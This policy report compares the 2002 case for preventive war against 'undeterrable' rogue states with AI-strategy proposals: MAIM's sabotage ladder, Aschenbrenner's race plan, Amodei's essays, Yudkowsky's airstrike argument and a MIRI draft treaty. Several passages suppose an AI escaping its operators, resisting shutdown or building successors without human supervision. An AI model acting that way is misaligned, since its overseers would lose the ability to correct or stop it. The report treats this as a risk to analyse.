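# Undeterrable Rivals and the Case for Preventive Action Against AI Projects

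## Why has fear of undeterrable leaders been used to argue for attacking first?

To deter an opponent is to persuade it not to act. States have relied on deterrence for centuries, and the United States and the Soviet Union depended on it for their survival during the Cold War. An undeterrable opponent is one that could not be persuaded in this way. People who fear such an opponent have argued for attacking first, on the grounds that if threats will not restrain a hostile leader once he has a terrible weapon, his enemies should stop him before he gets it. American officials and commentators made this argument about Iraq before the invasion of 2003. Some writers on artificial intelligence now reason similarly about states that might build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, and discuss sabotaging or striking the projects that might produce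 it.

### Deterrence, prevention and pre-emption

*Grand Strategy* (McCallion, 2025), an explainer for the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, separates two forms of deterrence. Deterrence by denial uses a capable defence to convince an opponent that his attack would fail. Troops dug in along a border deter mainly in this way. Deterrence by punishment convinces him that even if his attack succeeded, retaliation would do him more harm than the victory was worth, as with missiles aimed at his cities. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, points out that most governments combine the two.

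Suppose that a leader would gain *B* from a successful attack and puts his chance of success at *s*. He also expects retaliation with probability *q*, which would do him harm *C*. Leaving everything else aside, he attacks if *s* × *B* is greater than *q* × *C*. Denial lowers *s*, while punishment raises *q* or *C*. All four numbers are the leader's own estimates, so a threat does not affect his calculation if he does not believe or understand it.

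The calculation also leaves out what a leader expects to happen if he does not attack. Mazarr and colleagues stress that leaders compare an attack with its alternatives. A leader who expects disaster from inaction will therefore accept poor odds. When Soviet leaders considered invading Afghanistan in 1979, they worried mainly that a client state might leave the communist camp, and this led them to play down the risks of the invasion.

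Fear of undeterrable leaders has been used to argue for attacking first for the same reason that a threat deters only when it comes with a promise of restraint. McCallion takes this point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that "One more step and I'll shoot" works only if the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't". A man who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop and may grab for the gun.

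A government that doubts that deterrence will work may consider striking first. A pre-emptive strike responds to an attack that the defender believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's air strike on Egypt in June 1967, after Egyptian forces had massed in Sinai, although historians still dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. Prevention, or preventive action, is sabotage or attack against a threat that may arise later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive because the reactor had not started up and any Iraqi bomb was years away.

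The difference between pre-emption and prevention also matters in law. Jurists who accepted pre-emption often looked for visible signs that an attack was coming, such as an army mobilising at the frontier. A weapons programme that might succeed in five years gives no such sign.

### The argument about rogue states

"Rogue state" is a mostly American term for a hostile government that supposedly ignores international rules and the usual restraints on the use of force. In *Confronting Backlash States*, Lake (1994), then President Clinton's national security adviser, applied the label to regimes he wanted the United States to contain and eventually transform. After the Clinton administration replaced the term with "states of concern", O'Sullivan (2000) observed in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric* that "rogue state" had never had objective criteria. In practice, the older label had meant Cuba,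 Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

The label returned under George W. Bush, and with it came a case for using force. The main official text is the National Security Strategy of September 2002, the document in which a US president sets out his security policy. Its fifth chapter, the White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the hands of rogue states and terrorists. Reduced to its steps, the argument of that chapter and of the commentary around it goes like this:

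1. The leader is hostile.
2. He accepts risks that other leaders would refuse.
3. Threats will therefore fail to restrain him once he has the weapon.
4. His enemies can disarm him now at a tolerable cost.
5. So they should act now.

The chapter describes hostility in the most detail. It lists five marks of a rogue state: rulers who brutalise and rob their own people, contempt for international law, determination to acquire weapons of mass destruction, sponsorship of terrorism, and hatred of the United States together with a rejection of basic human values. A government could show all five and still take care to survive. None of them is evidence of how its leader responds to a threat, so premise 2 needs separate support.

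The White House contrasted rogue leaders with the Soviet Union, which it described as a "generally status quo, risk-averse adversary", at least after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It argued that retaliation alone was "less likely to work" against rogue leaders because they gambled with the lives of their people and the wealth of their nations. It said Soviet leaders had treated weapons of mass destruction as a last resort, while the new enemies saw them as "weapons of choice".

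Some participants in the debate over Iraq wanted to keep relying on threats, including a nuclear threat if necessary. Pollack (2002), in *Why Iraq Can't Be Deterred*, conceded that this sounded reasonable, since deterrence had worked against Moscow for 45 years. Anyone who rejected the proposal had to show that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, was a different sort of opponent.

Brookings' *A Last Chance to Stop Iraq* offered an episode from the Gulf War as proof. Before the fighting began in 1991, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq of "terrible consequences" if it used weapons of mass destruction, mounted terrorist attacks or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Saddam still tried to send terrorist teams to America and blew up the oil fields. The commentary says he "simply gambled" on which two of the three acts would not lead Washington to end his regime. But he did not use chemical weapons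 against the coalition, and the commentary accepts that this was probably because he feared retaliation. A leader who chooses which warnings to ignore is taking large risks, but he is also taking the warnings into account. The episode therefore supports premise 2 much better than premise 3.

A Hoover Institution commentary doubted deterrence for a different reason, the risk of misjudgement. It allowed that deterrence "might possibly work", assuming Saddam would for once read American intentions correctly. A leader may care a great deal about survival and still blunder into a war because he thinks the other side is bluffing.

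Premise 3 is also stronger than much of the official text. The White House said that traditional deterrence "will not work" against terrorists who seek martyrdom and have no state to lose, but it said only that the threat of retaliation was less likely to work against rogue leaders. It also left room for deterrence by denial, saying that preparations to limit the damage from an attack would help deter those who had such weapons by persuading them that they could not get what they wanted. Yet the passage that rules out waiting for the enemy to strike first cites "the inability to deter a potential attacker" as one reason, without distinguishing terrorists from heads of government.

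Bush had already linked the two in his June 2002 speech at West Point (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2002). He said "unbalanced dictators" could put their weapons on missiles or pass them secretly to terrorist allies. But a cool-headed ruler might also risk a secret transfer, because retaliation is less likely if nobody can trace the weapon.

The strategy offers less on premise 4. The chapter comes closest to estimating losses when it promises forces capable of "rapid and precise operations to achieve decisive results". The Hoover writer was bolder, calling the prospect of street fighting in Baghdad "pure nonsense" and guessing that Saddam would be "out faster than a marine on liberty". Washington Examiner's *The Obsolescence of Deterrence* (2002) reported that most critics feared such fighting, along with chemical or biological attacks on American troops or on Iraq's neighbours,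 and dismissed these fears as "mere prudential objections". But even if a leader is certain to ignore every threat, whether it is wise to attack him still depends on the losses the attack would cause and whether it would remove the weapon.

To justify acting now, the White House stretched the meaning of "pre-emption". In its 2002 strategy, it argued that governments must adapt the idea of an imminent threat to enemies whose weapons are easy to hide and can arrive without warning, and it defended action even when the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain. Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* noted that the concept also included prevention, since it covered strikes without specific evidence of a coming attack. The strategy therefore often uses "pre-emption" for what strategists call prevention. The White House did add that the United States would not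 use force against every emerging threat, and that other nations should not use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression.

Mazarr and colleagues give a reason for caution about inferring from a leader's temperament that threats will fail. They examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to protect other countries from attack, and studied four in depth. They concluded that intensely motivated aggressors "can be impossible to deter", but they were describing governments whose sense of threat came close to paranoia. Desperation seemed to drive aggression more often than opportunism did. Threatening a frightened government further, or declaring a policy of disarming it by force, may therefore make matters worse. The study covered large conventional attacks on American allies and partners, not nuclear blackmail, so applying its findings to rogue states requires caution.

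### What an AI project is

Applying the same argument to AI systems requires two terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence far exceeds humans at nearly all such tasks. A state that had it could in principle use it to do the work of a vast number of scientists, engineers and military planners at once, without rest.

Developers build such systems with compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. In a training run, thousands of chips process enormous amounts of data for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside a model until it performs well. The finished numbers, called weights, are stored in a computer file that someone with access can copy. Developers then need more chips to run the model. An attacker could target any part of this process, for example by corrupting the training run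 through a cyberattack or destroying the data centre with a missile.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways that the people responsible for it can no longer direct, correct or stop. This has no close counterpart in a nuclear programme, because a bomb may go off by accident but does not pursue its own course of action.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described these ideas in the language of nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They compare AI chips to uranium because the new form of power depends on this scarce material. They also observe that merely pursuing a decisive breakthrough could tempt rivals to act while they can still stop it.

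### Three grounds for calling an opponent undeterrable

Writers can call an opponent undeterrable on three grounds: character, capability and loss of control. These categories are this report's way of sorting the texts and do not come from any of them.

An opponent is undeterrable by character when the leader's aims or appetite for risk make threats ineffective, even though retaliation is possible and a more ordinary leader would fear it. Saddam Hussein, as the 2002 commentaries portrayed him, is the standard example. In the arithmetic above, the cost *C* is real, but the leader cares too little about it or refuses to believe it will come.

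Undeterrability by capability does not require an unusual leader. The new weapon or AI would protect its owner from retaliation, so even a sensible government would have nothing left to fear. Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, meaning that each side can absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that removes this capability, for instance by locating an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that stops whatever survives the first strike. They use the term "strategic monopoly" for a position in which one state holds such power over all others, including nuclear-armed ones. *C* then falls to nearly nothing.

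The 2002 strategy contained a weaker version of this idea, warning that weapons of mass destruction might let a rogue state blackmail the United States and its allies out of resisting aggression. A few warheads would not have protected a ruler from all retaliation, but they might have made Washington hesitate to defend a neighbour. The rogue-state argument therefore rested mostly on the ruler's character, but also on the concern that his weapons could deter the United States.

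The remaining ground, loss of control, concerns the danger from an AI that no government commands. Suppose that a state hurries to finish a powerful system before its rivals do, and the system escapes its operators. Foreign governments could not deter the system by threatening that state, because its leaders could no longer call the system back.

These grounds require different evidence. If historians showed that Saddam Hussein weighed every risk carefully, they would undermine the claim about his character, and therefore premise 2. They would not show whether an AI can find submarines in the open ocean, which depends on sensors, physics and military engineering, or whether operators can shut down a system that resists them. Evidence about leaders' character therefore bears directly only on undeterrability by character. It may matter indirectly to the other grounds, since a reckless government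 is more likely to skip safety precautions and a vicious one would do more harm with a strategic monopoly.

The grounds also have different implications for the period before the weapon exists. A leader who disregards threats by temperament may well disregard a threat to bomb his laboratories, in which case only bombing them would stop him. A rational government seeking a strategic monopoly is still vulnerable while it builds, and so is one that has not yet lost control of its AI. Either might give up its project if rivals credibly threatened to wreck it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the arrangement that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, relies on threats made during this period.

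## Whom does the MAIM proposal treat as impossible to deter?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed regime in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the AI projects behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues modelled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear first strike. They expect great powers to respond to the threat, but do not rely on it to restrain terrorists or small pariah states. They also fear that nobody could restrain a state, however ordinary its government, once it controlled a superintelligence.

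### What rivals have to fear

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when a state races to build superintelligence, its rivals have reason to stop it whether or not it can control the system. The state may gain a strategic monopoly if it keeps control, and it endangers everyone, including itself, if it loses control in its hurry. Officials in Beijing might therefore agree that an American project threatened China even if they disagreed about whether American engineers could control a superintelligence.

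In a milder case, a state might build very powerful AI and keep control of it, but still face enemies who could destroy the state. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "subnuclear dominance", and their examples include new kinds of drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. The owner of such weapons could coerce other countries, but a nuclear-armed country could still retaliate if its existence were at stake. Only a strategic monopoly would make its owner undeterrable by capability, and that would require AI to defeat nuclear deterrence, which they claim only that it might do. They add that superintelligence would speed up all later military invention, so a country that alone possessed it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

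In Hendrycks and colleagues' account, states compete to protect themselves rather than to dominate, so the argument does not depend on a wicked or reckless leader. The White House strategy of 2002 emphasized the brutality of rogue rulers and their hatred of America, but here the state that others fear could be the United States. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.) Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future power, which gives a declining state a reason to attack early.

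### The ladder and the stalemate

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the ways of stopping a project as an escalation ladder, a series of steps of increasing severity:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence services find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers quietly damage the work, so that the finished AI disappoints its makers.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** The attacker disrupts a data centre or the services it needs, and accepts that the victim will notice.
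4. **Strikes on data centres.** The attacker destroys the buildings and chips with missiles or other weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that this would probably be unnecessary.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens things the rival values that have nothing to do with AI.

A government considering a bid for dominance also knows about this escalation ladder. If it expects its rivals to escalate as far as necessary, it expects to lose its project before completing it, and so has little reason to start. Its rivals reason the same way about their own projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the result is a stalemate that delays superintelligence, makes some accidents less likely and leaves nobody with a monopoly. They believe the leading AI powers are already in roughly this position, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

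Under the MAIM proposal, governments would have to work to maintain the stalemate. They would explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Large data centres would be built far from cities, where a strike would endanger fewer people. Rivals would also have some view of what happens inside the data centres, which would help to assure each state that its project will be left alone if it is restrained. Schelling thought every threat needed an assurance of this kind.

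The threat works mainly through denial, since the attacker takes away what the state was trying to get. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues doubt that this is enough. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they object that a state loses its AI programme if it gives in to the threat and much the same thing if it doesn't, so it might as well defy the threat.

Deterrence then depends heavily on how likely the sabotage is to work. Suppose a monopoly would be worth *B* to a state, the project costs *K*, and rivals will disable it with probability *m* before it succeeds. Leaving everything else aside, the state builds if (1 − *m*) × *B* is greater than *K*. If the monopoly is worth five times the cost of the project, the state will build unless it puts the chance of successful sabotage at 80 per cent or more. If the monopoly is worth a hundred times the cost,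 that threshold rises to 99 per cent. A government might well value lasting supremacy at more than a hundred times the price of the data centres.

Two parts of the proposal make these numbers less discouraging. The threat of wider hostilities, the top rung of the ladder, adds deterrence by punishment because they would impose losses that the state could avoid by stopping. The threats are also mutual, so a government that is confident it can disable any rival's project has less to fear from staying out of the race, which lowers the value of winning it.

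Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Rehman that MAIM can be useful even if a state keeps racing. To protect its data centres from sabotage, the state must spend money and effort that it would otherwise spend on research. If its rivals threaten to act against the most dangerous methods, it may choose safer ones. They hope MAIM will delay a destabilising superintelligence for some years, until governments can agree on arrangements that each side can verify.

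### Deterrable until the project is finished

MAIM depends on governments that can be deterred, so it does not treat China the way the rogue-state argument treated Saddam Hussein. Governments must notice the danger to their AI projects and hold back because of it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "constrains the intent of superpowers". If a state were undeterrable by character, its leaders would go on building and there would be no stalemate. MAIM does resemble the argument about Iraq in one way, since rivals attack a project early because they could not live with the result.

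Threats no longer protect anyone once the same government has a strategic monopoly or has lost control of its system, however cautious its leaders are.

Deterrence under MAIM therefore has a deadline, unlike ordinary nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power that fails to stop a rival from building warheads can still deter their use by threatening to retaliate, but a country cannot rely on retaliation once a rival has a strategic monopoly. If its threats seem not to be working, it has to carry them out while the project is still vulnerable or accept the monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell and the American debate over China's bomb as nuclear precedents for this temptation to act early. So although MAIM assumes that rivals can be deterred, it includes a case for preventive action against any rival that is not deterred in time.

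### Terrorists and pariah states

Hendrycks and colleagues take a different approach to "rogue actors", which they define as "terrorist groups and small pariah states". They consider these actors "less predictable" and propose limiting what they can do instead of trying to change what they intend. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers from diverting them. Developers would guard model weights against theft. AI companies would build safeguards into their systems to prevent their use in attacks, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for dangerous pathogens.

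The main dangers that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes from undeterrable groups are biological weapons and cyberattacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure. A small group might attempt either with an AI well short of superintelligence, using stolen weights and far fewer chips than a developer needs to train a leading model. Threatening to bomb a giant data centre would not deter a group that doesn't need one, so there is a practical case for controlling materials whatever one thinks of the group's psychology.

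But pariah states also matter to the stalemate between great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a clear escalation ladder would deter little if rogue regimes or extremist factions obtained "large troves" of AI chips. They write that MAIM, like MAD, works only if destabilising AI capabilities are "restricted to rational actors". This is the closest they come to the argument of 2002, because it separates governments that threats can restrain from others that must not get these capabilities.

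"Rational" here means that a government weighs consequences and wants to survive. A government can do both and still torture its prisoners, sponsor terrorists and break every treaty it has signed, so being shunned by other countries is poor evidence that a regime is irrational. "Less predictable" is also a weaker description than "undeterrable". If a ruler's reactions are hard to forecast, his enemies should be less confident that any particular threat will work, but he may still care about keeping his power and his army.

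Grouping pariah states with terrorists hides a difference in what each has to lose. A terrorist cell may have no territory, and its members may want to die. The rulers of a pariah state have cities, power stations and a capital, and if they are training a large AI model, they probably have a large data centre too. The White House strategy had grouped the two in a similar way. In their definition, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang name no such state and give no history of how one responded to threats.

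Some critics complained that MAIM did not meet the assumptions behind MAD, including rational leaders. Hendrycks and Khoja later replied that such comparisons were generally unhelpful because MAD had survived several strains on its own assumptions. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfectly rational leaders in Washington, Moscow and Beijing, but it also weakens the case for excluding pariah states on grounds of temperament. If deterrence between superpowers can tolerate some irrationality, anyone who makes that case has to explain why a small state's irrationality would cause deterrence to fail.

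### If a pariah state obtained the chips

The plan for pariah states relies on keeping chips and weights away from them. Smugglers might get around it, or a larger country might supply an ally. Hendrycks and colleagues explain why they want to prevent this, but not what other governments should do if it happens.

On these premises, if nobody can count on threats to restrain a pariah state and chip controls have failed, the remaining option is to disable its AI project. The abstract describes sabotage as the response to "any state's" aggressive bid for dominance, which would include a pariah state's. The attacker could use the same escalating steps, but with little hope that the target would stop of its own accord. This reasoning would be close to the argument about Iraq, applied to a data centre instead of a weapons laboratory.

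Their argument is not conclusive, because a pariah state might have enough chips to cause trouble and still be nowhere near a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that leading AI developers need hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. A small, poor country would struggle to assemble this, and other governments might notice if it did. Those governments might then try a threat before using force, since even an erratic ruler may not want to lose such an expensive facility.

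The danger of carrying out an attack would also vary. A weakly armed regime might have little ability to retaliate, so sabotage would be more tempting there than in China or the United States. North Korea has nuclear weapons, so an attack on its territory could lead to a catastrophe even if its AI project were minor. The term "small pariah state" covers both kinds of country and does not indicate which risks are worth running.

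### Sabotage and the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues published the paper in March 2025 and revised it in April. They first wrote in the executive summary that states trying to secure their survival "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", then changed this to "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence".

The new wording replaces an attack with a warning and narrows the target from "competing" projects to destabilising ones. Any company or country building AI for profit could count as "competing", and a state that expected attacks on all such projects would have no reason to restrain itself. If the threat covers only destabilising projects, the state can pursue others without being attacked, so the revised sentence describes deterrence more accurately than the original.

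The change appears in only part of the paper. The revised abstract still describes a regime in which a bid for dominance "is met with preventive sabotage by rivals". In a newsletter introducing the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that rivals would "threaten or employ preventive sabotage". The revision could not have removed sabotage altogether, because other governments would soon ignore threats from one that never meant to carry them out. The main change is that the state seeking dominance gets a warning and a chance to stop before anyone attacks.

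In answers to frequently asked questions, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks. They present MAIM largely as a description of how threatened states would behave, with advice on making that behaviour less dangerous. Varun Krovi, executive director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said in the fund's *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation* that the paper was "not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action". This does not contradict the denial, because he was endorsing the whole strategy, which also includes chip controls and domestic chip manufacturing. But forecasting that great powers will sabotage one another's projects can make sabotage seem normal, especially when the forecasters also advise governments on how to organise it.

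### The case as restated in September 2025

Hendrycks and Khoja are more willing to say that sabotage could be right. They argue that a state pursuing total dominance through superintelligence can be regarded as committing an act of war. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance deserves that description and that the threat is self-defence.

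Hendrycks and Khoja's case depends heavily on what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds a better one. Two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, had pointed out that the United States and China were probably only months apart, which made a decisive lead seem unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. It could also cause a loss of control, since people would supervise very little of the work, so even the racing state's allies would have reason for alarm.

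Hendrycks and Khoja cite the heads of two AI companies as evidence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that a temporary lead might become a durable advantage, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had discussed doing a decade's research in a year or a month. These statements are better evidence of what companies hope for than of what will happen. But Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends only on the weaker claim that a government cannot stake its survival on the companies being wrong. That may be enough to justify spying and contingency plans, but bombing a data centre requires much more justification than a possibility.

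MAIM's proponents also describe it as "AI preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, though the usual term for this is prevention. They call a rival with sole access to superintelligence an "imminent threat", stretching the meaning of imminence much as the White House did in its 2002 strategy. But their trigger for action is more specific than that strategy's. They say disruption would "clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation without human help.

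Several critics doubt that rivals could see such a threshold or agree on where it lies. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can survive some vagueness. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would be long enough to react.

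Hendrycks and Khoja also imagine a hypothetical rival that pursues superintelligence "at all costs". Other governments would begin with limited interventions and make clear that worse could follow. If the rival refused to negotiate and kept fortifying its data centres, these governments would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerence and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not specify these steps, but the proposal's escalation ladder ends in missile strikes and wider hostilities, which suggests military force. They do not believe that a real state would behave this way if it anticipated the response.

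Fortifying data centres is also doubtful evidence of belligerence. A government has an obvious defensive reason to protect its data centres if rivals have already begun sabotaging them. Rivals who mistook its fear for aggression could drive it to the kind of desperation that the RAND study of aggression since 1945 warned about.

Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that fear can push states into war. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. They write that escalation is "unavoidable" if states are rational and do not cooperate. On this account, the government most likely to start a war is one that understands its position well and expects to be at another country's mercy within a few years.

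## How do other writings on the race to superintelligence describe rivals?

Other writers also fear that one country will build superintelligence before anyone is ready, but they disagree about whom to fear and what to do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have wanted democracies to stay ahead of dictatorships. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it, so he wants all governments to stop. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, has considered what the United States could do if China were about to build AGI first. In September 2026, some news outlets ran headlines saying that he wanted to bomb Chinese data centres.

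### Aschenbrenner's plan to win

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the path to superintelligence. He writes that "authoritarians could use superintelligence for world conquest" and that rogue states could use it "to threaten annihilation". He mainly has China in mind as the authoritarian power. The rogue states are North Korea and Iran, which he fears could steal a finished model from an American company.

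Aschenbrenner criticizes the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), citing the tens of millions who died under Mao Zedong, the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms and the threats against Taiwan. Yet he writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", and allows that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence. He uses the party's record as evidence of what it might do with enormous power. He does not claim that its leaders ignore threats, and his plan depends on their reacting sensibly once they see that they have lost the race.

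His fear of China therefore rests mostly on capability, which he illustrates mainly with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's military technology being 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. He supposes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year would then bring more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would give the same advantage the coalition had.

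The Gulf War is a poor guide to a fight with a nuclear power, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner addresses nuclear weapons separately, predicting that better sensors would locate submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He considers this likely but gives no engineering estimates. These methods would have to work completely, since a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities.

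Aschenbrenner also argues that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Robot police and soldiers would never join a coup, and AI could watch every citizen for signs of dissent. During the Cold War, the United States could contain the Soviet Union and hope that it would change or collapse. If he is right, that hope would be gone, and losing the race would be far worse than losing an ordinary contest for influence.

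Aschenbrenner worries that North Korea would use superintelligence for blackmail. The country already has a biological weapons programme, which may be limited by its small number of top scientists, and stolen superintelligence could do those scientists' work. He asks what new germs its rulers would then use to "hold us hostage", a fear similar to the White House's in 2002. He does not say whether a threat of retaliation would deter North Korea's leaders, although a ruler who uses a weapon for blackmail usually wants to survive and get what he demands.

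Aschenbrenner discusses attacking first as a danger. He expects that early on "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", because countries that are behind will have little time to disable the leader's data centres before missile defences or drone swarms might protect the leader for good. Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned similarly when they proposed MAIM nine months later, but they wanted a stalemate rather than the American victory that Aschenbrenner wants.

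Aschenbrenner advises guarding the AI companies' secrets, building the largest data centres in America and having the companies work more closely with the military. He hopes for a lead of about two years, which would let American developers pause for six months if they needed to make a system safe. Once victory was certain, Washington would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted rules on safety and proliferation. He thinks this offer could avert "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects.

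But Washington would make this offer just when China had the strongest reason to attack. Beijing would have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country that, according to Aschenbrenner, could soon destroy its nuclear forces without serious losses. He dismisses an early arms control treaty as "fanciful" because each side would be too tempted to break it and race ahead. An American government with a strategic monopoly would face a similar temptation to break its word, and nobody could punish it. He himself says that anyone would find it hard to resist using such power.

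The plan might also only postpone preventive action. Aschenbrenner compares the final settlement to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, which he describes as "ultimately underwritten by American military power". If North Korea began building a superintelligence in defiance of that settlement, American leaders would presumably consider force. The two-year lead has also not appeared. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that America led China by months. Aschenbrenner had warned that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety".

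### Amodei's move from speed to pacing

Amodei described a similar strategy, which he called "entente", in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He wanted a coalition of democracies to develop AI quickly while keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its worst adversaries would become isolated and eventually prefer those benefits to competing with a stronger enemy.

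Only a government that responds to threats and rewards would accept such a bargain, so Amodei does not treat China as undeterrable by character. Like Aschenbrenner, he worries about what a dictatorship would do with overwhelming power. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, he argued that export controls could decide whether China got the millions of chips it would need to keep up. If China did not get them, the United States and its allies might be the only countries with the most powerful AI, at least for a time.

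In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei was not confident that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country with very powerful AI, which might find submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among possible AI-enabled tyrants, but also included democratic governments and AI companies. He proposed keeping chips from autocracies, strengthening democracies with AI, and limiting what democratic governments could do with it at home.

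In 2024 Amodei wanted the democracies to move fast enough to gain a clear advantage. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. He had become more worried about AI systems improving their successors, which he believed was starting to happen across the industry.

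This change does not require him to trust China. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles despite distrusting each other, and a government can negotiate about the pace of AI while withholding chips. Chinese officials could reasonably have read the 2024 plan as a bid for a strategic monopoly, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect other states to sabotage, but Chinese officials would have less reason to sabotage projects whose pace they had helped to set.

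### Yudkowsky, MIRI and the rogue data centre

Yudkowsky rejects the race altogether. In a March 2023 article for *TIME*, he argued that if anyone built superintelligence under present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. On this view, an American system would be as deadly as a Chinese one, so he supported neither side. He wanted governments to halt large training runs everywhere, including those run by their own armies, and to track all specialised chips sold.

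He also wanted governments to enforce the halt. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war between nations less than a violation of the moratorium. He argued that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs.

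In this passage Yudkowsky calls a building "rogue". Its owner might be an elected government that had never threatened anyone, and it need not have broken a promise, since he was writing about countries that had not signed the agreement. American officials had called states "rogue" because of how their rulers behaved, whereas Yudkowsky uses the word because of what the chips could produce. His argument relies on loss of control, because he thinks nobody could deter an AI that had already escaped.

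The governments he threatens with airstrikes could still be deterred. If they shared his view of the danger, they would stop to save themselves. The threat matters for governments that think he is wrong and expect to control what they build. Even if they don't believe AI could cause extinction, they know that missiles could destroy an expensive data centre, and they would not want to lose one.

A comment under *on the rationality of deterring asi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared Yudkowsky's proposal with the escalation ladder in MAIM. The commenter thought the underlying ideas were not very different, but said Yudkowsky had not described a ladder or explained how governments would reach an agreement, track the chips or detect cheating.

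In November 2025 Aaron Scher and several colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used about 20 times the 10²⁴ limit to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the agreement would ban training runs of a size that developers have already completed.

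The draft would also require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need around two years at full speed to reach the banned total, and longer in practice. The limit is meant to prevent a small, unmonitored cluster from secretly doing a forbidden training run. It would have to be lowered if researchers found ways to train dangerous models with less compute, so the draft also restricts some kinds of AI research.

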